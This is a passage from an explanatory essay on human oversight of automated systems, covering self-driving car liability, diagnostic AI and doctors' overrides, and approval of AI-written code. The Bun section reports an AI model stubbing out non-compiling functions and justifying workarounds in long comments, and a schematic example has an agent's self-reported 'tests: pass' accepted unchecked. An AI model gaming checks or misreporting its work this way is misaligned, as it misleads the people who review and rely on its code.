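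Zerilli and colleagues conclude that, with limited exceptions, institutions should not use such systems for high-stakes decisions until the systems are significantly better than people. Once a system is reliably better, they would let it do that part of the work without a human supervisor. Even an alert supervisor can make matters worse by overriding a more accurate system, as in the benefits example.

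This is persuasive as a rule for finished products, but it doesn't cover how to develop them. A developer has to test a car on real roads while it still drives worse than a person, and during that time someone must watch it. Uber's later changes show what that supervision requires. When it resumed testing in December 2018, it put two people in each car again, limited time in the driver's seat to four hours a shift, and installed a camera system that alerted the driver and a supervisor if the driver looked away for several seconds. It also cut the maximum speed from 45 to 25 mph.

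### A jury divides the fault

Millions of private drivers now supervise automation without Uber's three weeks of training. Tesla's Autopilot steers and controls the car's speed, but the driver must watch the road throughout. In April 2019 George McGee was using it in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and reached down for it. His car went through a T-junction at about 60 mph and hit a parked vehicle. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside the vehicle, and seriously injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

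McGee accepted that he had made a mistake and settled with the families separately. The families also sued Tesla in federal court, arguing that it had let drivers use Autopilot on roads it was not designed for and had encouraged them to trust it too much. Tesla replied that McGee alone was to blame. He had been pressing the accelerator, which overrode the car's control of its speed.

In August 2025 the jury in *Benavides v. Tesla* found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%, and set compensation at $129 million. In Florida each party generally pays only its own share, so Tesla owed about $43 million of that. The jury also awarded $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla, bringing the company's total to about $243 million.

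Tesla said it would appeal. In February 2026 the trial judge, Beth Bloom, refused to overturn the verdict or order a new trial. One jury's percentages are a weak guide to other cases, because another jury could easily give more or less weight to McGee pressing the accelerator.

Even so, the verdict shows that a court can blame a driver for looking away and also blame the company that made it easy to do so. In Tempe, the criminal court considered only the driver's part. The Florida jury assigned two-thirds of the fault to McGee, but it also awarded punitive damages of nearly five times Tesla's share of the compensation. Punitive damages are meant to punish, so the jury evidently thought Tesla had done something worse than make an understandable engineering error.

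### Are robotaxis safer than people?

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, has followed Zerilli's advice by removing the driver. Its taxis carry passengers in several American cities with nobody at the wheel, although remote staff can advise the software when it gets stuck.

The most detailed peer-reviewed comparison with human drivers comes from Waymo's own employees. Kristofer Kusano and colleagues (2025) studied 56.7 million miles of driverless travel in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin. They compared the cars' crash rate per mile with that of human drivers on similar roads in the same areas, adjusting the human figures for unreported crashes. Waymo's cars had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 85% fewer crashes with a suspected serious injury. The second figure is much less certain, with a range from 39% to 99%, because serious crashes are rare.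 Waymo later reported about 90% fewer crashes with serious injuries and about 80% fewer with any injury, based on 127 million miles up to September 2025.

A study by Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re counted liability claims, a measure closer to legal fault. Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo's cars led to two bodily injury claims, while human drivers would have led to about 26.

Waymo wrote or co-wrote all of this, though outsiders can check part of it because federal regulators have required companies to report such crashes since 2021. The comparison with human drivers raises harder questions, because the human average includes drunk drivers, tired drivers and people in old cars with bad brakes. In a 2022 simulation of fatal crashes, Waymo's researchers instead compared its software with a model of a driver who is never impaired and always watches the road. The modeled driver avoided 62.5% of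 the collisions and the software avoided 75%, a much smaller advantage than in the headline figures.

The data cannot yet settle whether robotaxis kill fewer people than human drivers do. Americans have roughly 1.2 road deaths per 100 million miles, so average drivers would cause only one or two over Waymo's 127 million miles. Even with no deaths, a company would need about 250 million miles to show with 95% confidence that its rate was lower. Waymo's figures are also weak evidence about other companies' cars, which may be much better or worse.

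A fleet of driverless cars can have a low overall crash rate even if every car shares the same fault. In late 2025 the school district in Austin reported that Waymo's cars had illegally passed its stopped school buses about 20 times. Waymo recalled its software to fix the problem, but the district reported further violations after an update. No child was hurt in those incidents. If one had been, Waymo could hardly have defended itself with its overall crash rate, because it knew about this danger. Its safety record is good evidence that running the service is reasonable, but it must also justify how it handles each fault it knows about.

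### Giving the duties to the company

Traffic law assumes that a car has a driver. In September 2025, police in San Bruno, California, stopped a Waymo taxi after an illegal U-turn and found nobody they could ticket.

A California law that took effect in July 2026 lets police issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" to the company instead. The company must pass the notice to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles within 72 hours. The notice carries no fine, so a single one may cost the company nothing, but it gives the department a record of violations, and the department can restrict or suspend a company's permit. This makes more sense for software than a fine for each offence, because a human driver's illegal turn may be a momentary lapse, while the software may make the same turn in every car until someone changes it.

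Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 goes further by dividing the driver's duties in advance. Before a car can legally drive itself, the government must authorise it, and a company, called the authorised self-driving entity, must take responsibility for how it drives. The company has to keep the car safe and law-abiding for as long as the authorisation lasts. Regulators can fine the company, order it to put things right, or suspend or withdraw the authorisation. The safety principles must be designed to make self-driving cars at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", a stricter standard than the human average used in most of Waymo's comparisons.

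Some authorised cars will still need a person who can take over, whom the Act calls the user-in-charge. While the car is driving itself, that person has immunity from prosecution for the way it drives. If the car speeds on a motorway while the user-in-charge reads a book, the user commits no speeding offence. The user remains responsible for matters such as insurance and children's seat belts. If the car asks the user to take over, the immunity ends after a set transition period.

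This is close to a legal answer to the moral crumple zone, because the Act doesn't require a person to watch the road or hold them responsible for failing to. But the handover revives Bainbridge's problem, because someone who has been reading for an hour must understand the traffic and start driving within the transition period. Much will depend on how long that period is and how safely the car responds if nobody takes over.

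The immunity would not have helped Vasquez either, because it covers only authorised cars and Uber's was a prototype. A safety driver testing an unauthorised car in Britain can still face prosecution for careless driving, so the change gives the least protection to the people with the hardest supervisory job. In 2025 the government said it aimed to bring the full scheme into force in the second half of 2027.

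Victims have a simpler route to compensation. Under an earlier British law, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, the insurer pays when an insured car causes an accident while driving itself, so the victim does not have to prove that a programmer was careless. The insurer can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault, such as the manufacturer. The benefits claimant in the earlier example needed a rule like this.

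### If only the company is responsible

Someone who kills a pedestrian by driving dangerously can go to prison, but a company can't. If companies take over the driver's duties, it may seem that such a death will lead only to a payment instead of a trial.

Sometimes that is the right result. If a company took a reasonable risk that turned out badly, no individual deserves punishment, and looking for someone to punish would probably end in blaming the nearest technician. The victim's family should get compensation and an explanation, and the company should change the software.

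In Tempe, however, particular people at Uber decided to remove the second operator, to run the car without Volvo's emergency braking, and to leave the videos mostly unwatched. Investigators could have asked who made each decision and what they knew. Being able to charge the driver did not make prosecutors any more likely to pursue these people, and may have made it easier to stop with the driver. Holding a company responsible therefore need not remove individual blame, provided that someone investigates who made the decisions within it.

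The British Act makes it a crime for a company to withhold safety information from regulators or give them false information, with heavier penalties if someone dies or is seriously injured as a result. Senior managers can be criminally liable too. However, a manager who tells the regulator the truth about a bad decision has not committed this offence. As with the corruption findings in the Robodebt case, it is easier to hold people responsible for deceiving an overseer than for openly running a dangerous system.

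A case in San Francisco shows how responsibility can fall on the company when a car has no driver. In October 2023 a hit-and-run driver knocked a woman into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries. Cruise's first report to federal regulators left out the dragging. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits within weeks. Cruise's chief executive resigned, and the company dismissed nine other senior staff.

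Federal prosecutors later charged the company with filing a false report but charged no individuals. Cruise admitted the charge and paid a $500,000 fine under an agreement that let it avoid a conviction. The fine was trivial for General Motors, which had spent more than $10 billion on the business. Losing the permits did much more damage, because Cruise never resumed its driverless taxi service, and General Motors stopped funding it in December 2024.

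## Diagnostic AI that is more accurate than doctors

Unlike Waymo, which removed the driver from its taxis, hospitals have generally kept the doctor, even for tasks where software may be more accurate. A doctor may have to approve or reject the conclusions of a system that is right more often than she is.

### Where trials show that AI does better

The strongest evidence on diagnostic AI comes from breast screening. In Sweden, two radiologists ordinarily read every mammogram. The MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to either this double reading or reading with AI support. In the AI group, software gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10 and helped radiologists spot suspicious areas. Two radiologists read the mammograms that scored 10, and one read the rest.

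*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, reports results from a mammography screening trial. With AI support, radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it, and did 44% fewer readings. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) gives the trial's final results. Interval cancers, those diagnosed between a clear screening and the next scheduled one, occurred in 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without it. That difference could be chance, but the trial met its goal of showing that AI support was not more than 20% worse. Radiologists caught 80.5% of cancers with AI support and 73.8% without it, and in both groups they correctly cleared 98.5% of the women who did not have cancer.

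The trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer, or how many of the extra cancers would never have caused harm. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* (2026) argues that the benefit is probably real, because most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes.

The MASAI trial compared radiologists with and without AI support. No group used the software alone, so the trial can't show whether the software was more accurate than the radiologists, or whether they improved its results. The radiologists evidently did a lot that the software's risk score could not. If every mammogram in the control group was read twice, the 44% cut in readings means that about 12% of those in the AI group got a second reading because they scored 10, the highest risk score. In an interim analysis, radiologists called back only 2.2% of the women in the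 AI group for further tests, so they must have cleared at least four-fifths of the women with the highest score.

*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports how Google tested its software against radiologists on 115,973 old mammograms from five National Health Service (NHS) screening services. The software identified 54.1% of the cancers that doctors had found within 39 months, while the first radiologist to read each mammogram had identified 43.7%. But it cleared slightly fewer of the healthy women, 94.3% against 95.2%. Per 1,000 women, it would have caught almost two more cancers and raised about nine more false alarms. This is good evidence that AI can beat a single radiologist at finding cancer in past cases. When the researchers ran the software at 12 working sites, without letting it affect anyone's care, the new data differed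 enough from the old that the threshold for flagging a mammogram as suspicious needed resetting.

AI also helps doctors find adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. Sánchez cites a randomised trial of 685 patients in which doctors found at least one adenoma in 40.4% of patients without AI and 54.8% with it. In another trial, with 1,058 patients, the rate rose from 20.3% to 29.1%. The software marks a spot on the screen during the examination, and the doctor can check it immediately.

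### Where superiority is mostly a claim

Diagnosing a patient from a whole medical history is harder, and there is much less evidence that AI does this better than doctors. Sánchez found one randomised trial, in which 50 doctors worked through up to six written cases, some with access to GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023. The median score was 76% for doctors who had GPT-4 and 74% for those who did not. GPT-4 alone scored 92%, so the doctors apparently gained almost nothing from a tool that was better at the task than they were. But the trial's main purpose was not to test GPT-4 alone, and the written cases already included the relevant facts from examining the patient.

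Microsoft claims a larger lead for a newer system. *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* (Berz, 2026) cites the company's claim that the system solved up to 85% of a set of case studies, more than four times the rate of experienced doctors. Microsoft did not let those doctors consult colleagues or reference books, which they would do in a hospital.

Hospitals sometimes buy software before anyone independent has tested it. Hundreds of American hospitals used a model from the health records company Epic to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. According to Sánchez, researchers eventually checked it against 38,455 hospital stays and found that it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false. The hospitals had the records to work out the error rate, but the doctors could hardly have done so themselves because they saw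 the alerts one patient at a time.

### When an override helps

Suppose a machine gives yes-or-no diagnoses and gets a share *e* of them wrong. A doctor reviews them all. She overrides a share *a* of the wrong answers, which makes them right, and a share *b* of the right answers, which makes them wrong. On average she removes *a·e* errors per case and adds *b·(1 − e)*. Her review therefore improves the results only if

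*a·e > b·(1 − e)*, or equivalently *a/b > (1 − e)/e*.

If a diagnostic AI errs in 5% of cases, a doctor's overrides can improve accuracy only if she overrides its wrong answers at more than 19 times the rate at which she overrides its right ones (0.95/0.05 = 19). If it errs in 1% of cases, she must override wrong answers at more than 99 times the rate for right ones.

In 10,000 scans, a machine with a 1% error rate gets 100 wrong and 9,900 right. A doctor who catches half of the errors corrects 50, so her review improves accuracy only if she overturns fewer than 50 of the 9,900 right answers, or about one in 200. If the machine's error rate were 5%, she would correct 250 errors, and her review would improve accuracy as long as she overturned fewer than one in 38 right answers.

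To improve on the machine's results, the doctor must be right in more than half of the cases where she overrides it. She can do this even if she is less accurate than the machine overall, provided she overrides it only for a good reason, such as a symptom that the software had no information about. The standard is stricter when there are more than two possible diagnoses, because she may replace one wrong answer with another.

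The calculation treats all errors as equally bad, which is a poor assumption in cancer screening. Suppose that two in every 1,000 of the software's all-clears miss a cancer. If all errors counted equally, the doctor would have to override the wrong all-clears at more than 499 times the rate of the right ones for the overrides to help. If missing a cancer is as bad as 100 false alarms, the required ratio falls to about five. A hospital therefore can't tell whether its doctors' overrides are helping until it decides how many false alarms it would accept to find one more cancer.

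### Whether doctors override well

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation despite evidence against it, and is part of what Zerilli and colleagues call the control problem. Automation bias lowers *a* in the calculation.

Sánchez describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms on a standard scale. The radiologists saw suggested ratings that supposedly came from a new AI product, but the researchers had made them up. After ten correct suggestions to build trust, the researchers gave 40 more, of which 12 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists gave the correct rating 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was right but only 19.8% of the time when it was wrong. So they corrected about a fifth of the wrong suggestions and rejected about a fifth of the right ones.

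| Radiologists' experience | Wrong suggestions corrected (*a*) | Right suggestions rejected (*b*) | *a/b* | Overall error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Little | 19.8% | 20.3% | 1.0 | 38% |
| Moderate | 24.8% | 18.7% | 1.3 | 36% |
| Extensive | 45.5% | 17.7% | 2.6 | 29% |

Because 30% of the 40 suggestions were wrong, a radiologist needed a ratio above 2.3 to do better than accepting them all. Only the most experienced group achieved this, narrowly, with a ratio of 2.6. With a system that had a 5% error rate, the ratio would need to be above 19.

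Real hospitals probably do better than this. Choosing a slightly different rating is much less serious than missing a cancer, and radiologists would presumably reject fewer suggestions from a system they had found reliable. But they might then also catch fewer of its errors.

Software can also mislead doctors by failing to mark something. In another study in Sánchez's review, ten NHS breast-screening readers assessed 60 examinations with and without AI. When the AI missed a cancer, they typically caught it 71% of the time on their own but only 39% of the time with the AI. The researchers included unusually many of these errors, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Still, readers overseeing an AI may be much worse at catching its mistakes than their unaided skill suggests.

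Training doctors about AI does not fully protect them from its wrong advice. In one trial of 44 doctors who had taken a 20-hour course on AI, those who received deliberately wrong suggestions from a language model still reasoned less accurately than the others. The course may have helped somewhat, but the trial had no untrained doctors for comparison. In another experiment, the same wrong advice misled doctors about equally whether it was attributed to AI or to a human expert. Doctors evidently find it hard to reject confident advice, whatever its source. But a fault in widely used software can affect far more patients than one mistaken colleague, because it can mislead doctors in every hospital that uses the software.

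As with the improved benefits software, an upgrade may leave doctors with errors that are harder to catch. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compared two versions of a commercial mammography system on past cases. The newer version improved mainly on cancers that people could also find. It gave its top score to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had already found, up from 87.1%. For interval cancers, which screening had not found, the figure was about 45% for both versions.

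### Loss of skill

Bainbridge's warning that operators lose skills they seldom use may also apply to doctors who work with AI. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres who had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The centres introduced AI in late 2021 and then used it or not depending on the date of the examination. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The share of patients in whom the doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% of 795 to 22.4% of 648, a relative fall of about a fifth.

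Later patients were assigned to colonoscopy with or without AI by randomly chosen dates, but this did not make them comparable to earlier patients. The later group was slightly younger, which tends to lower the rate, and included more men, which tends to raise it. The decline remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex. But they had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI, so something else that changed that winter could be responsible. The number of advanced adenomas (the more dangerous kind) per examination hardly changed. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, a comment on research by Okumura and colleagues, is more reassuring about colonoscopy with AI.

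The evidence for deskilling is suggestive, but so far it rests mainly on this one study. If the effect is real, patients who come when the software is off get a worse examination than they would have got before the hospital bought it. The hospital would also overestimate its doctors' ability to act as a backup. It could test for deskilling fairly easily by switching off the AI on random days and tracking what its doctors find.

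### Malpractice law and the better machine

In *When AIs Outperform Doctors* (2019), the law professors Michael Froomkin and Ian Kerr and the computer scientist Joelle Pineau argue that American malpractice law will eventually push doctors out of diagnosis. The law requires doctors to meet a professional standard of care. Once software is demonstrably better at some diagnosis, a patient whose doctor did not use it can argue that the care fell below that standard and sue both the doctor and the hospital. A doctor who uses the software but overrides it takes "a terrible malpractice risk", because if she is wrong, the patient can show that the machine was right and usually is. Her safest course is to agree with the software. Hospitals will then have less reason to pay for her opinion, and fewer people will train in her specialty.

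They worry most about the long-term effects on medical knowledge. Developers need human diagnoses to train and test new systems. If software consistently mistakes one disease for another, and doctors treat patients accordingly, the records may contain no cases where a patient got the right treatment, and nobody would have the data to discover the mistake. They call this a "diagnostic monoculture" and note that cost-cutting could produce it even without malpractice law.

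As a remedy, they would change the standard of care to require a doctor to participate meaningfully in diagnosis. They considered alternatives, such as taxing the software to pay for a corps of expert radiologists. They admit that their proposal would be expensive, because hospitals would have to pay for both the machine and the doctor.

It could also harm patients. If doctors override as badly as the less experienced radiologists in Dratsch's experiment, current patients would get worse diagnoses so that future systems could have better data. Froomkin and colleagues recognise this conflict and want rules that balance society's interest against the patient's. But a doctor who overturned a correct diagnosis under such a rule would probably struggle to justify it to the patient.

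Doctors could participate without having the final say. A hospital might ask them to read a random sample of scans before seeing the software's answer, and order another test whenever the doctor and the software disagree. The doctors would keep practising and produce independent data. If a doctor wrongly disagreed with the software, the result would usually be an unnecessary test for the patient. A court might not count this as meaningful participation, since most patients would have no doctor involved in their diagnosis.

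### Berz's reply

Berz, writing about English law, disputes the claim that better statistics create a duty to use or obey a machine. A doctor is generally not negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion would accept what the doctor did. Since a 1997 case, that opinion must also have a logical basis. Courts have used this test to examine why doctors did not use an available diagnostic technology, so the law puts some pressure on them to adopt better tools. But Berz argues that legal responsibility depends on what a human decision-maker could reasonably understand and act on, which a low average error rate does not establish.

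She argues that a duty to use AI arises only when an institution has validated and endorsed the system and doctors know enough about it to make informed judgments. She distinguishes the information that must be available before a hospital adopts the system from the help doctors need to interpret each result. This would shift part of the burden of justification from doctors to the people who design, approve and endorse the software.

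Berz also warns that a system can do well on average while harming a minority. Sánchez cites a study by Obermeyer and colleagues of an American program that selected patients for extra care. The program used past spending as a measure of illness. Hospitals had spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so the program often passed over Black patients who needed help. In a simulation, using a direct measure of illness raised the share of Black patients among those selected from 17.7% to 46.5%. An institution could have found the problem by checking results by race, which a doctor looking at one patient's score could not do.

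Berz's case for validation is stronger than her case for interpreting individual results. Sánchez warns that an explanation produced after the software has reached its answer may increase doctors' trust without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones. A strict requirement to explain each result might also excuse doctors who ignore an opaque system that has proved much safer for patients like theirs. If a hospital has measured the system's errors in its own patients, including minorities, that seems a better reason to rely on it than a persuasive explanation.

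In practice, Berz and Froomkin may disagree mostly about timing. Suppose the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence, whose guidelines English courts often consult, endorsed a well-tested diagnostic system. A doctor who refused to use it would need a good explanation, and the pressure that Froomkin and colleagues describe would begin. But under Berz's approach, an institution would first have to publicly endorse the decision. For the sepsis model, that would have meant asking the hospitals for their validation before asking any doctor why she had ignored an alert.

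Sánchez cites a September 2026 article by Sokol reporting that NHS Resolution, the body that handles negligence claims against the NHS in England, has received its first claims in which AI may have been a factor. Berz argues that courts may draw conclusions against a hospital or developer that fails to preserve or disclose information about a system under its control. Sokol advises doctors to record why they accepted or rejected an AI recommendation, and not to accept one merely because the system produced it.

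### How mock jurors judge a disagreement

An American malpractice claim may go before a jury. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment by Michael Bernstein and colleagues on how jurors might react to AI. They asked more than 1,300 members of the public to judge invented lawsuits against radiologists, one over bleeding in the brain and the other over a chest abnormality. They randomly assigned participants to one of five versions. One did not mention AI. In the others, the AI had either found or missed the problem, and some of these versions included its error rate.

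The radiologist missed the bleeding in every version of the brain case. With no AI, just over 56% of participants sided with the patient. When the AI had also missed the bleeding, 50% did, but that difference is too small to rely on. When the AI had found it, nearly 75% sided with the patient. Information about the AI's errors made participants more lenient toward the radiologist. When both had missed the bleeding and participants knew how often the AI's all-clears were wrong, only a third sided with the patient.

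A follow-up experiment with 282 participants suggests that people are less likely to blame a radiologist who reads a scan before seeing the AI's result. In both versions, the AI flagged a brain scan and the radiologist wrongly cleared it. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* (2026) reports that nearly 75% of participants found that the radiologist had failed in their duty of care when the radiologist read the scan only once, after the AI flagged it. That fell to 53% when the radiologist had also read it beforehand. An independent first reading might also reduce automation bias, because the radiologist has already formed a view, but it would use up some of the time that AI is supposed to save.

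These participants read short summaries and did not deliberate as a real jury would, so the percentages are a rough guide. The results still support Froomkin and colleagues' claim that overriding a machine is legally risky. The risk is also one-sided, because a radiologist who correctly overrides the AI has no injured patient to sue her. She could be right in most of her overrides and still be sued over a wrong one. Grayson Baird, who worked on both experiments, worries that radiologists will go along with the AI to protect themselves, and that patients will face anxiety and unnecessary tests as a result.

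### When no doctor makes the decision

If a machine diagnoses patients without a doctor, its maker is the obvious party to hold liable. LumineticsCore, formerly called IDx-DR, examines photographs of the retina for damage from diabetes. The American Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised it in 2018 to do this without a specialist checking the images. The trial behind that decision, which Sánchez summarises, included 900 people with diabetes. The system detected 87.2% of those with the eye disease and cleared 90.7% of those without it. The trial compared these figures with targets set in advance, so it showed that the system was good enough for screening, not that it was better than eye doctors.

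Digital Diagnostics has said that it accepts liability for its system's diagnoses and carries malpractice insurance. The American Medical Association adopted a policy in 2019 that developers of autonomous medical AI should do the same. This arrangement is sensible because the company controls the software and can include the cost of claims in its price, while the clinic worker who takes the photographs can't check the result.

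But accepting liability does not necessarily mean paying for every mistake. Suppose 200 people with the disease take the test. At the trial's rate, the system would miss about 26 of them. If it was working as well as the FDA expected, those who lost their sight might have no negligence claim, so they would need the company to promise compensation without proof of fault.

Utah is testing whether AI can take over part of a doctor's job that state law reserves for licensed people. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (2026) explains that the state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can temporarily waive state rules for companies that want to test AI. In January 2026 the state began a 12-month trial with the company Doctronic. Its chatbot asks patients about side effects and changes in their health, then recommends whether to renew a prescription that a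 clinician wrote. It can't start a new treatment or change a dose.

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained in an April letter that it had learned of the agreement only after it was made, and recommended suspending the trial. KSL's *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* reported in July that five AI specialists, none of them doctors, oversaw the programme. Doctronic's executives would not say whether they had asked the FDA for permission. Utah kept the trial going but dropped two drugs from the list, according to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026).

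Origo's *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026) reported that in October 2026 a doctor still had to approve every renewal in the Doctronic system, which people often describe as autonomous. In the early results, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations. They disagreed with the rest, about 6.5% of all requests. In the other 28% of cases, the AI flagged a need for more information or a closer check, which doctors considered too cautious 31% of the time. The State of Utah says that doctors agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other, and that the disagreements generally involved mild risks.

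These figures come from the programme itself, and agreement is a poor substitute for accuracy because a doctor who approves too quickly would also agree with the AI often. To apply the override calculation, Utah would need to know who was right when the doctor and the AI disagreed, and how many harmful renewals both approved. The state has commissioned an independent evaluation, which could provide some of this information before the state lets Doctronic work without prior approval.

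Utah has already agreed to reduce human review for another company. Since 5 October 2026, Nolla Health's software has prescribed eight acne creams and gels to new patients. According to HealthDay, a doctor checks the prescriptions for the first 100 patients before they go out. For the next 400 patients, a doctor reviews them weekly after the AI has sent them, and after that checks at least 10% once a month. Nolla met the licensing board before the trial began, and a doctor the board chose oversees the reviews. The drugs are fairly safe, so reviewing prescriptions after they are sent makes more sense than it would for heart medicine.

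Utah's AI office says that companies in its trials remain responsible for their actions, according to The Western Journal's *AI Is Replacing Doctors Already*. Politico reported in January that Doctronic had bought malpractice insurance covering its AI, and the state has since had the company's terms changed "to clarify liability". As long as doctors approve every renewal, an injured patient can also sue the doctor who approved hers. Nolla's prescriptions will carry a clinician's name even though no person writes them, its chief executive told the Los Angeles Times. At the last stage, as many as nine in ten could be issued in the clinician's name without any doctor ever looking at them.

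## AI-written software and the people who approve it

A programmer who approves code written by an AI agent is in much the same position as a clinician whose name goes on a prescription that no doctor has read. At many software companies, a developer gives a task to an agent, which writes the code and submits it as a pull request, a proposed change to the company's shared code. A server then tests the change automatically. If it passes, a named person approves it and the company merges it into the product.

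*The Responsibility Vacuum* (Romanchuk and Bondar, 2026) points out that a passed test shows only that the program still does what someone thought to check, not whether those checks were enough or whether the change does what anyone wanted. The approver should judge both, but the company's records look the same whether the approver studied the code for an hour or just saw that the tests had passed and clicked a button.

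### When changes arrive faster than anyone can understand them

Romanchuk and Bondar compare the rate at which changes need approval (G) with the approver's verification capacity (H), the rate at which a person can understand those changes. A company can raise G almost without limit by running more agents at once, but H grows at best in proportion to the number of reviewers.

Suppose an approver has four hours a day for reviews and needs 20 minutes to understand a typical change properly, so her H is 12 changes a day. She can understand every change if the agents submit ten a day, but if they submit 60, she has four minutes for each. Romanchuk and Bondar argue that somewhere between those rates, the time per change falls below the minimum anyone would need to work out what a change does. They call the ratio of G to H at that point τ (tau). If the minimum is ten minutes, she reaches that point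 at 24 changes a day, so τ is 2. Beyond it, they say, review stops affecting the decision and becomes a ritual in which she goes by the test results.

Their definition concerns a decision D and any possible decision-maker E. E has *authority* over D if the organisation recognises E as the one who makes the decision, whether or not E understands it. E has *capacity* for D if E can work out, in the time available, what the decision involves and how it might go wrong, well enough to warrant responsibility for it. A "responsibility vacuum" exists when the decision has taken effect and nobody has both:

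*Vacuum(D) ⇔ Occurred(D) ∧ ∀E: ¬(Authority(E, D) ∧ Capacity(E, D))*

A decision can be made without anyone having both the authority and the capacity to make it. An approver with 60 changes a day has the authority to approve them but not the capacity to judge them. A colleague may understand one of the changes but lack the authority to approve it.

If such a change causes a failure, investigators can trace its approval without finding anyone who understood it, even though everyone followed the procedure. The approver relied on the tests, but the evidence that they passed may have come from the agent itself. In one of Romanchuk and Bondar's schematic examples, a program marks an agent's work as tested if the agent's report contains the words "tests: pass", without running the tests itself.

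### Whether more tests make it worse

Companies usually respond to a bad change by adding tests. Romanchuk and Bondar accept that extra tests catch errors, but they argue that the tests also reduce reviewers' understanding of the code. Reading a test result is much quicker than reading code, so an approver who is short of time will look at more results and less code. As this becomes normal, reviewers lose touch with the code, and H falls even if the company employs just as many of them. Romanchuk and Bondar distinguish this from automation bias, because someone with four minutes per change has little choice but to trust the results.

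This claim is presented without measurements. The argument also depends on the assumption that test results replace reading, but they could guide it. If a test reliably rules out one kind of error, the approver can spend her four minutes looking for other kinds, and her H may rise. Which effect is larger probably depends on how good the tests are and whether her employer lets her use the time she saves.

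### Half a million lines in 11 days

Bun is a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser, and it has more than 22 million downloads a month. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, bought it in December 2025. In May 2026 Bun's creator, Jarred Sumner, used a pre-release Claude model to translate it from the programming language Zig into Rust, which prevents many of the memory errors that kept causing leaks and crashes. The old code had 535,496 lines, not counting comments. Sumner supervised up to 64 copies of Claude at a time and merged the new version after 11 days. He describes the work in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026).

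If a careful reader gets through 400 lines of code an hour, reading the old code once would take about 1,340 hours, or 167 eight-hour days. At that rate, the change Sumner merged, which added 1,009,272 lines, would take about 315 days to read. At its fastest, Claude wrote about 1,300 lines a minute, 195 times this reading speed. If Sumner had spent 11 eight-hour days only reading, he could have read about 3.5% of what he merged.

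Sumner relied mainly on Bun's existing tests. His team had written them in a third language, TypeScript, so they worked on both versions. On one Linux system, more than 60,000 tests made nearly 1.4 million individual checks. He merged the new version only after the whole suite had passed on all six combinations of operating system and processor and he had confirmed that the tests were really running.

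Two other copies of Claude reviewed each change before it went in. They saw only the new code, not the reasoning of the copy that wrote it, and had instructions to assume the code was wrong. One of the bugs they caught would have made Bun free the same piece of memory twice.

Sumner spent most of his time supervising this process. He reviewed the translation rules and tried them on three files before having Claude translate all 1,448. He checked that the AI reviewers were catching real discrepancies, and he compared a lot of the old and new code himself. At one point Claude started replacing functions that would not compile with empty ones and writing long comments to justify its workarounds. Sumner told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of justification, and the problem stopped within hours.

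The translation still broke some things that had worked before. Sumner lists 19 known cases, all of which his team has fixed. In one, Claude set a size limit to 64 as a placeholder and left a comment saying that a later stage would supply the real value. This cut the number of file names Bun could store from 8.4 million to about 270,000, which some real projects exceeded. Two AI reviewers should have seen the line, and the tests evidently included no project large enough to expose it. A person who read the comment would have had a good chance of noticing the problem.

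By Sumner's count, the new version also fixes 128 bugs left in the last Zig version. He works for the company that sells the model, so his account calls for some caution, but outsiders can check parts of it. He says Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, has run on the Rust version since June. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) found the names of 563 Rust source files in his own copy of the tool.

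If each of the 6,502 changes leading to the new version counts as a decision, nobody had time to understand most of those decisions. But Sumner also made one large decision, to merge the whole translation. He had written the original version of Bun, and he knew how Claude had produced the new one and what the tests covered. He could explain why he thought it was ready and, later, what had gone wrong. He arguably had both the authority and the capacity to make that decision.

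Sumner had a working program to compare the translation with and an unusually large set of tests. Few projects are this easy to check. When an agent writes a new feature, there is no old version to compare it with, and the agent may write the tests as well.

### A company that doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of pull requests each engineer merged per month within a year. The average active developer submitted 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. By then the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as AI-written.

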